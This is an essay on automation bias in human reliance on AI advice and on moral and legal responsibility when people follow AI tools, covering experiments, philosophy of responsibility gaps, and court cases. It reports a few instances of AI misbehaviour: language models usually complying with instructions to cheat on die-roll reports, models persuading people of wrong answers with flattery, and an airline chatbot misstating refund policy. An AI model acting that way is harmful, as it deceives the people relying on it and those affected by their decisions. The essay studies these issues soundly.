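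In the flight simulator, the gauges were always right, so students should have rejected any instruction from the aid that contradicted them. Students with the aid followed the target no better than students without it, so they don't seem to have used the attention they saved by ignoring the gauges. This weakens the defence that relying on a usually correct aid left them more attention for the joystick.

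Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, try to measure influence separately from agreement. They analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical images and heart traces. Clinicians and AI agreed up to 81% of the time, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied a lot and was greatest for X-rays. For MRI scans, clinicians tended to stick to their first answers, so they benefited less from the AI than they could have.

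### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

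The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after a course in AI literacy, but the 14-point gap between the groups overstates automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases. A physician in the other group who ignored every wrong recommendation would still have lacked good advice on those cases, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group working without AI would have separated the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of good advice.

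Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, compared people who could consult a language model with people who could not. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers had chosen questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

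In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat of the experiment, the rate fell from 44% to 3%, and the effect was just as strong when participants saw the advice without asking for it. When no money was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100, and people without it rated theirs at 30.

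In three of the experiments, some participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Leaving confidence aside, we can use these payments to calculate what the advice cost them. In the first experiment, participants without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, so they lost about 8 cents on average over six questions. Those with AI got 17% right and declined 2%, so they lost about 38 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

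Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such poor advice cannot have been sensible delegation. This conclusion seems hasty, because participants didn't know the questions had been picked to defeat the model. Someone who can answer about a quarter of them unaided might reasonably expect a chatbot to do better. The payments provide stronger evidence of bias. When people had money at stake, they consulted the same model less and got more answers right, which suggests they had doubts, or knowledge of their own, that they hadn't been using.

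In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces, half real and half synthetic, were real. The participants received guidance that supposedly came from either humans or an AI and was right exactly half the time. Such guidance is no better than a coin toss, so anyone who can do better than chance should ignore it. Among people given the AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in humans made no such difference among people given the human guidance. The researchers could assign the guidance but not the attitudes, so some other difference between people who like AI and the rest may explain the result.

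Repeated use may not teach people which AI tools to believe unless they find out when the tools are wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Trust was high from the start, rather than building up as the model proved itself, and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

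### Relying too little

Other research finds the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on medical second opinions, reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one trial, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself.

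In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. The estimates were calibrated, so statements rated 90% likely to be true were true 90% of the time. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. They gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but put too much weight on their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, though this did little harm to their judgement.

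In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate in those uncertain cases added almost nothing. The participants were therefore worth consulting mainly when the AI was uncertain, rather than as a check on its confident decisions.

A single habit can make a person both over-rely and under-rely on AI. In 100 cases with the 95% aid from the earlier example, the person and the aid disagree 23 times, and the aid is right in 19 of those. Suppose the person switches to the aid's answer in half of the disagreements, whichever side is right. They gain 9.5 correct answers and lose 2, so their accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%. A psychologist who studies only the four disagreements where the aid was wrong will find that the person abandoned a right answer half the time, while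 an economist who studies all 23 will find that the same person should have switched every time and reached 95%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 171 decisions where the physician was wrong at first and the system was right, physicians adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, they kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time.

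Physicians thus gave up more than a third of the right answers that the system contradicted, which looks like automation bias. But by the same counts the system was right 87.5% of the time, so physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer than by using their judgement. Nobody had told them to expect that accuracy. The result also applies only to exam-style questions, whereas a physician with a real patient has information that the system lacks.

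When physicians thought a cited source supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues regard this as a safety risk. Relying on apparent support was also reasonable, even though it sometimes misled physicians, because the system was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support and on 66% of the others.

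The harm automation bias does depends on how often the aid is wrong. Many experiments make the aid wrong in a third or half of cases so that the effect can be measured. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Adopting a wrong prediction harmed pathologists' performance in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. Those 12 were still a tenth of the cases where the prediction was wrong, so the total was low in large part because the model was accurate.

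### Why people over-rely

Linda Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. They may also slack off when they share a task with a computer, as people do in groups, and treat the computer as an authority. Some results fit the idea that people save effort. Agarwal and colleagues' participants tried less hard when the AI was confident, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants consulted the AI less when mistakes cost them money. But the students in the flight simulator reported making as much effort with the aid as without it, so if they were saving effort, they don't seem to have been aware of it.

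Time pressure makes it harder to check an AI's suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with trained pathology experts, participants' estimates moved further towards the AI's suggestions when time was short, but cases of automation bias didn't become more common. Time pressure may make people move towards an AI's answer more often than it makes them abandon a correct answer of their own.

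Many researchers suspect that fluent, confident prose makes language models especially hard to resist. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to reply, but they didn't vary the fluency of the advice. Jones and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of wording. Their participants were much more likely to change their minds after a conversation with the model than after a bare statement of its answer, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews research which found that people rely less on a model that expresses uncertainty in the first person. Wording therefore matters, though the wrong instructions in the flight simulator were effective without being eloquent.

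*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest evidence on inexperience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The higher figures again include the benefit of good advice. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was accurate more than twice as often as the least experienced.

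Experience doesn't necessarily make people better at telling good advice from bad, because experts reject more good advice as well as more bad. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore a correct AI suggestion, especially one that contradicts their first diagnosis. The paper attributes this mainly to how expert people feel they are. An experienced radiologist is therefore well placed to use a mediocre aid, but may ignore too much good advice from an excellent one.

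### What helps

A remedy for automation bias that merely makes people more suspicious of the AI will look successful in any experiment where the AI is usually wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

A common proposal is to have people answer before they see the advice. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), experiments have found that this reduces over-reliance. It also takes more effort, and people tend to like such systems less. How much it protects them is less clear. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered first. Jones and colleagues' participants did too, but when they had no feedback, a consistently wrong model still persuaded them about half the time.

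Warning people about AI errors helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI that made systematic errors assisted them with the first 60 images, and they then classified 25 more alone. People followed the AI's mistakes less often when told it was wrong 20% of the time, and this warning worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. But a warning that an AI is sometimes wrong doesn't help people identify its errors, and in the third experiment, people with AI support still made more errors than people who had worked alone from the start.

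Explanations seem better suited to that, but their record is mixed. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and gave some of them explanations of its output. Making the AI seem more transparent directly reduced how often people abandoned correct judgements for wrong advice. But it also increased their trust in the AI's competence and made them feel that the AI was more responsible for the result, and both led them to accept more wrong advice.

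*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that even details that look relevant can mislead. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants followed its advice more when they were shown that the assessments agreed, but showing them a conflict had no effect. Written explanations improved accuracy, but with an AI that is usually right, anything that makes people follow its advice more would tend to do the same.

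Paying people for accuracy had a modest effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. Two of the experiments reminded participants of the stakes before every question. In one of these, payment raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined to answer from 2% to 8%. People without AI who faced the same stakes declined 41%. Holding people accountable may help less than one would hope. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

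Feedback on the correct answer had the largest effect of any of these remedies. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the consistently wrong model's success rate was 48% without feedback and 21% with it. But feedback is often missing where it would matter most. Physicians may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and investors may wait years for an outcome.

A warning about the particular case is a possible substitute. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage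 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a general warning, the signal gave them a reason to doubt some recommendations and accept others. But it came from other models, so a physician who followed it without thinking would also have scored higher.

Giving advice less often may help experts who rely too little on AI. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of financial decisions with an AI that either gave advice on every decision or gave none on some, chosen at random. Getting advice on only some decisions made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept it, apparently because constantly comparing the advice with their own view was tiring. It tended to make other people less willing. Since the advice was always sound, the same design could reduce mistakes for some people and increase them for others.

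### Control of the person or of the outcome

When a false alarm leads a pilot to shut down a healthy engine, the alarm determines what the pilot does, but the computer doesn't control the pilot. A false alarm has no purpose, and a system that misleads people at random doesn't move them towards any particular end. Errors of omission fit the description of control even less well, because the aid has displayed nothing. Similarly, a walker who trusts a stuck compass and ends up in a bog has controlled their route badly, and it would be odd to say that the compass controlled the walker.

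Many of the people in these experiments could also have acted differently. Some consulted a bad adviser less when a few cents were at stake, and others learned to reject one after a few rounds of feedback. If controlling a tool means that you would act differently if its advice got worse, these people had some control but didn't fully use it. A junior radiologist who cannot see that a suggested rating is wrong has less control. She has the authority to reject the suggestion but no good way of deciding when to, so she may accept it whether or not it is correct.

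Deference becomes more dangerous when somebody else chooses the tool's errors. The physicians whose assistant secretly steered them towards harmful decisions may have been no more gullible than those in the Pakistani trial. When a seller has arranged the faults, deference leads to mistakes that increase the seller's sales, rather than the scattered mistakes caused by an aid that is merely faulty. An investigator could check for this by seeing whether the wrong recommendations tend to favour the same product.

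## Who is responsible when a person follows an AI tool

A patient arrives at a hospital with symptoms that fit two illnesses. The drug for either one would seriously harm someone who has the other, and no test can tell them apart in time. The doctor suspects the first illness, but a diagnostic program recommends treating the second. She knows the program has a better record than she does, so she follows it. The program is wrong, and the patient loses a kidney.

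The doctor's prescription contributed to the harm, so she bears causal responsibility for it, as do the hospital that bought the program and the company that built it. This doesn't settle who is morally responsible, meaning open to blame or praise, or who is legally responsible. Under Douer and Meyer's entropy measure, a doctor who nearly always follows the program would have a small share of causal responsibility, but someone with a small share can still be seriously at fault. For example, we would blame a night watchman for sleeping through a fire, even though he changes nothing on most nights.

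### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible only if the person had control over what they did and either knew the relevant facts or was in a position to know them. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, trace both conditions to Aristotle. Being in a position to know is enough because ignorance is sometimes a person's own fault, as when a driver never checks the brakes.

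Relying on an AI tool can weaken both conditions. People have less control when the tool has already removed most options, when it acts faster than they can follow, or when they can't tell which of its answers to reject. The doctor could have refused the recommendation, but she had no good way to tell when refusing would help. Her knowledge was limited too, because the program may have given no reasons she could check, and its maker may not have told her which patients it handles badly. Users can even be wrong about their own part in a decision, as many of the Greenfields analysts probably were.

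A person with little control or knowledge can still be to blame. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) describes how justifications, excuses and exemptions can remove blame. A person is justified if a weightier duty required what they did, as when they break a promise to help a friend move because their own mother needs urgent care. Coercion or blameless ignorance can excuse someone. Young children are exempt because they can't yet respond to moral reasons well enough. But people can be to blame for the situation that excuses them. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame them for getting into the car. Similarly, a doctor who skipped the training session on an AI tool's known weaknesses can't use ignorance of them as an excuse.

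### Matthias's argument for a gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the owner what a machine will do, which passes control from the maker to the owner. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

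1. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The programmers of a learning machine lack this control. They cannot read what a neural network has learned from its internal numbers, and can only try it out on examples.
3. The machine goes on learning from its surroundings once it is in use, and learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable.
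4. Operators often can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
5. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. So in a growing number of cases a machine does harm and we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since installation.

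The third step applies only loosely to many current AI tools. A language model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so its provider can test the same version that people will use. The second step applies better, since nobody can reliably predict a large model's answer by reading its weights.

The argument depends most on its first step, which seems too strict. Manufacturers rarely know which unit will fail, but they can know roughly how many will. Matthias considers this reply in a note and rejects it because a statistic can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. We don't demand such guarantees elsewhere, though. A drug company can't predict which patient will react badly, but we still hold it responsible for finding out how common bad reactions are and warning doctors about them.

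Matthias also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. They couldn't predict any single diagnosis, but they chose which kind of mistake patients would suffer more often, and patients can reasonably ask them to defend that choice.

### The people who switched it on

An obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to use the machine. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. If all goes to plan, it seems reasonable to hold that person responsible for the cars. But if a part is missing and the robots redesign the car to work without it, Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold the person responsible for everything that follows, although he denies that the robots decided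 anything.

Blame therefore depends on how carefully a person started a process, as well as on whether they started it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do, but this hardly excuses her, because she should have tried to limit the danger. Königs concludes that there is no responsibility gap when harm results from carelessness or malice. Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps has to identify cases where a careful person is excused because the machine was autonomous, but would have been blamed for doing the same thing with an ordinary machine. Königs doesn't deny that such cases may exist, but thinks nobody has specified them.

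Careless companies remain open to blame, which answers the common worry that companies will stop taking care if nobody can justly blame them. This is less reassuring when outsiders can't tell who was careless. If only the vendor knows what tests it ran, it may escape blame it deserves and so have less reason to test thoroughly.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects the gap for a different reason, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. That may be true in the long run, as people work out what to expect of those who build and use AI tools, but it is less help to a patient who is harmed before those expectations are settled.

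### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is contradictory. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, but there is no human we can blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do something if doing it is possible. So it must be possible to blame someone, which the definition denies. This argument works against their definition but not against Königs's, in which a gap is a case where the machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. His definition doesn't imply that blame would be fitting, so it involves no contradiction.

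Hindriks and Veluwenkamp had already proposed a more useful alternative in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), which is that we should worry less about missing blame and more about machines that are too risky. A machine has a "control gap" if the control it exercises falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A diagnostic program doesn't have this ability, but its makers can build it to behave as if it did, for example by warning the doctor when a mistake would be especially dangerous. If the program exposes patients to more risk than is morally acceptable, it has a control gap. The people who design, make and regulate it have a duty to close the gap, and they may be indirectly to blame for harm if they don't.

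An inspector can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt, whereas a responsibility gap appears only afterwards. The difficulty is deciding how much risk to accept. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that we may accept less risk from a machine than from a person, because we forgive some flaws that come with being human. But a patient might prefer a flawed program if the only alternative is an exhausted doctor.

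### Answering without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener claims that the usual problem with AI is too much responsibility rather than too little. He means answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. He holds people answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything they should have.

Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be wrong to blame him, but it would also be appalling if he told the parents that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he was careful.

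With AI, many people may be in the driver's position. Suppose Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan are both answerable for it, and Dan's share doesn't reduce Carol's.

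This view explains why victims feel that someone owes them something even when nobody was careless. Its weakness is that giving an answer may require very little of the people responsible. Six people might each tell a victim that they did their best, yet the victim may get no compensation and the car may be no safer. Kiener acknowledges that so much responsibility is hard to deal with in practice, and the difficulty grows when many people's decisions contribute to the harm.

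Kiener has also argued that people can voluntarily take on answerability they would not otherwise have, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. Someone who helped to build or use a system could commit to explaining the harm, apologising and trying to prevent it from happening again. But nobody can become blameworthy just by volunteering. A military commander who agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever a robot weapon does is still not at fault if they were careful. Few people may volunteer unless an employer or a regulator makes the commitment a condition of the job. According to Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, some makers of self-driving cars have already promised to bear responsibility for any accidents.

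Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because they can relieve people of choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients might be glad to let a machine choose. But the family of the patient who doesn't get the bed may still want somebody to explain the choice, and whoever set the machine's priorities will in effect have made part of that choice already.

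### Judging the doctor

Suppose, as in the earlier example about moles, that the doctor is right in 80% of cases like this and the program in 95%. The program is then right in about 83% of their disagreements. If both mistakes would do equal harm, she was right to follow it. She controlled the prescription but couldn't have known that this was one of the 17% of disagreements in which her own judgment was correct. Most of these philosophers would agree that she isn't to blame.

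Matthias thought that a human expert who was available to check a machine's diagnoses could take responsibility for them. This case shows why that may not work. The doctor was an expert and was present, but she could check the program only against her own opinion, which was less reliable than the program.

The doctor would be at fault, however, for not ordering a two-hour test if it would have settled the question and the patient could safely have waited. A 17% chance of destroying a kidney is a good reason to wait two hours. She would still have been right to think that the program was probably correct, but her mistake would have been to act as if she were certain of it.

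Other changes would shift the blame to someone else. If the company knew that the program confuses the two illnesses in patients over 80 and left this out of the instructions, the company is to blame and the doctor has an excuse. If the company warned the hospital but the hospital never told its doctors, the hospital is to blame.

In the remaining version, everyone was careful. By Königs's standard it is at most a harmless responsibility gap, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call it an accident. Kiener would add that the doctor, the hospital and the company all owe the patient an explanation. The patient may also be entitled to money because, as Königs points out, a duty to compensate may exist without blame. This combination seems right. If the hospital banned the program, it would be easier to find someone to blame, but its doctors would choose the wrong drug in 20% of these cases instead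 of 5%.

### The moral crumple zone

Even if the doctor isn't to blame, people may blame her anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the company behind it.

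One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors. But the pilots had little practice flying by hand at that height because of automation, and then had to take over in an emergency.

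In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about inattentive operators. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez bears some responsibility because she had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had designed a job in which someone did nothing for hours and then had to react within seconds, which people are known to do badly.

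A person can therefore be more or less of a crumple zone, depending on how far their share of the blame is out of proportion to what they could have done. A hospital adds to its doctors' blame but not their control when it tells them that they "make the final decision" while giving them four minutes per patient and no way to check the program.

Lima and colleagues (2022) warn that explanations can shift blame too. If a program gives reasons for its decisions, people may treat it as an agent that deserves blame and forget its developers. They may also blame the person the decision is about. Suppose a lender's software tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned £3,000 more. The refusal then looks like something she could have prevented, even if she had no way to earn more. Lima and colleagues argue that developers could exploit both effects to escape responsibility.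 They support this with earlier studies of how people blame machines, but did not run an experiment on explanations.

### Whom people blame

In 2021, Lima and colleagues used real bail cases from Florida to study how people assign responsibility. Two groups of 200 people read about an AI system or a human that either advised on bail or decided it. Participants blamed the AI about as much as a human in the same role and held it equally liable for compensation, although software has no money and cannot feel guilty. But they assigned humans more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task. They expected both to justify their actions.

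These results don't show how much blame remains for a person who works with the AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), more than 1,300 Americans acted as jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About 50% sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the brain bleed, compared with about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The figures for lung cancer were about 64% and 79%. Radiologists who agreed with the AI fared little better than those who used no AI, but those who disagreed with it fared much worse. Telling the jurors how often the AI raised false alarms helped the radiologist.

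The jurors' reaction is partly justified, because a radiologist should have a reason for dismissing a warning. But the jurors saw only a case in which the warning was correct, so a radiologist who had rightly dismissed a hundred false alarms before it would have looked just as careless. If doctors expect to be judged this way, they have an incentive to follow the AI even when they know it is wrong, and they may order unnecessary tests whenever it raises an alarm.

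*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found a more complicated pattern. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, they judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving standard care offered the doctor no similar protection. The two studies suggest that ordinary people often see following an AI as sensible, which counts against the idea that the nearest human always takes the blame. However, these were short written cases, and a real trial would include expert witnesses.

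People can also use a machine to avoid feeling responsible. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a set of experiments on this. Participants reported die rolls and earned more when the reported number was higher. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported for them. Honesty fell to between 12% and 16% when they only set the machine's goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

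Participants who chose "profit" never had to tell a lie or order one, but this doesn't excuse them, because anyone could see that a machine would make more money by misreporting the die rolls. The knowledge condition covers what people are in a position to know, so they can't escape it by giving vague instructions. The same applies to a company that rewards its tool for sales and deliberately avoids asking how the tool gets them.

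In other experiments, Köbis and colleagues had participants give written instructions to a person or a language model. When told to cheat fully, most human agents refused, but the models usually complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. So delegating to a machine can remove two obstacles to cheating: the delegator's discomfort and the conscience of the person who would otherwise have done the work.

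### Where the law finds the decision

Courts have to decide who made a decision and who must pay for it, but they can do so without settling what philosophers mean by responsibility. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses the system in its work.

The EU Court of Justice faced this question in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave her only a general outline because it regarded the details as a trade secret. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score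 and that the lender had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, since a lender can have the right to decide without really making the decision. The court didn't specify how strong the reliance has to be. A regulator could get some idea of how much a lender relies on the score by comparing similar applicants just above and just below the usual cut-off. If nearly all of those above it get loans and nearly all of those below it don't, the loan officer's judgment has little effect on the outcome.

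Moffatt v. Air Canada concerned advice rather than a decision. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the site said that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, and it ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but it would be odd if a company could avoid liability for a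 false statement by having software make it.

Mobley v. Workday, a case in federal court in California, is closer to the recruiter's situation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. In July 2024 the court allowed the main claims to go ahead because Workday could count as the employers' agent. The judge reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations are true, the software did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

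The AI Act instead imposes duties in advance. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

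| | User | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | A loan officer's approval doesn't stop the score from being the decision | The lender's reliance on the score determines whether the score counts as the decision | The agency must meet the rules on automated decisions if the lender relies strongly on its score |
| Air Canada | A passenger may rely on the chatbot without checking other pages | The airline pays for what its chatbot gets wrong | The tribunal did not consider any outside developer |
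| Workday | Mobley did not sue individual recruiters | Employers remain subject to discrimination law, though he did not sue them | The vendor may be liable as the employers' agent |
| AI Act | Overseers need the means to understand and override the system | Must appoint competent overseers and support them | Must build the system so that oversight is possible |

None of the four puts the main burden on the individual who clicks "approve", which should make moral crumple zones less common. The AI Act could still produce them, because an overseer with the right training and a stop button appears to have had control, and a deployer might point to this after an accident. An overseer can also be aware of automation bias and still not know which answers are wrong.

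Oversight is harder still when an AI agent takes hundreds of small steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she approved every reply, the agent would save her little time, but if she reviewed its work only once a month, she might discover too late that it had revealed unpublished results. They propose that she set out in advance the rules and values the agent should follow and the conditions for referring messages to her, then inspect what happened and revise these instructions. She would be answerable for what the agent does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

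This would give her more real control than a stream of approval requests she doesn't have time to read. But she can only write rules for problems she can foresee, and the provider knows much more about how its agent tends to go wrong. If the provider doesn't share that knowledge, it could answer any complaint by pointing out that she wrote the instructions.

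## Decisions made by groups that share an AI tool

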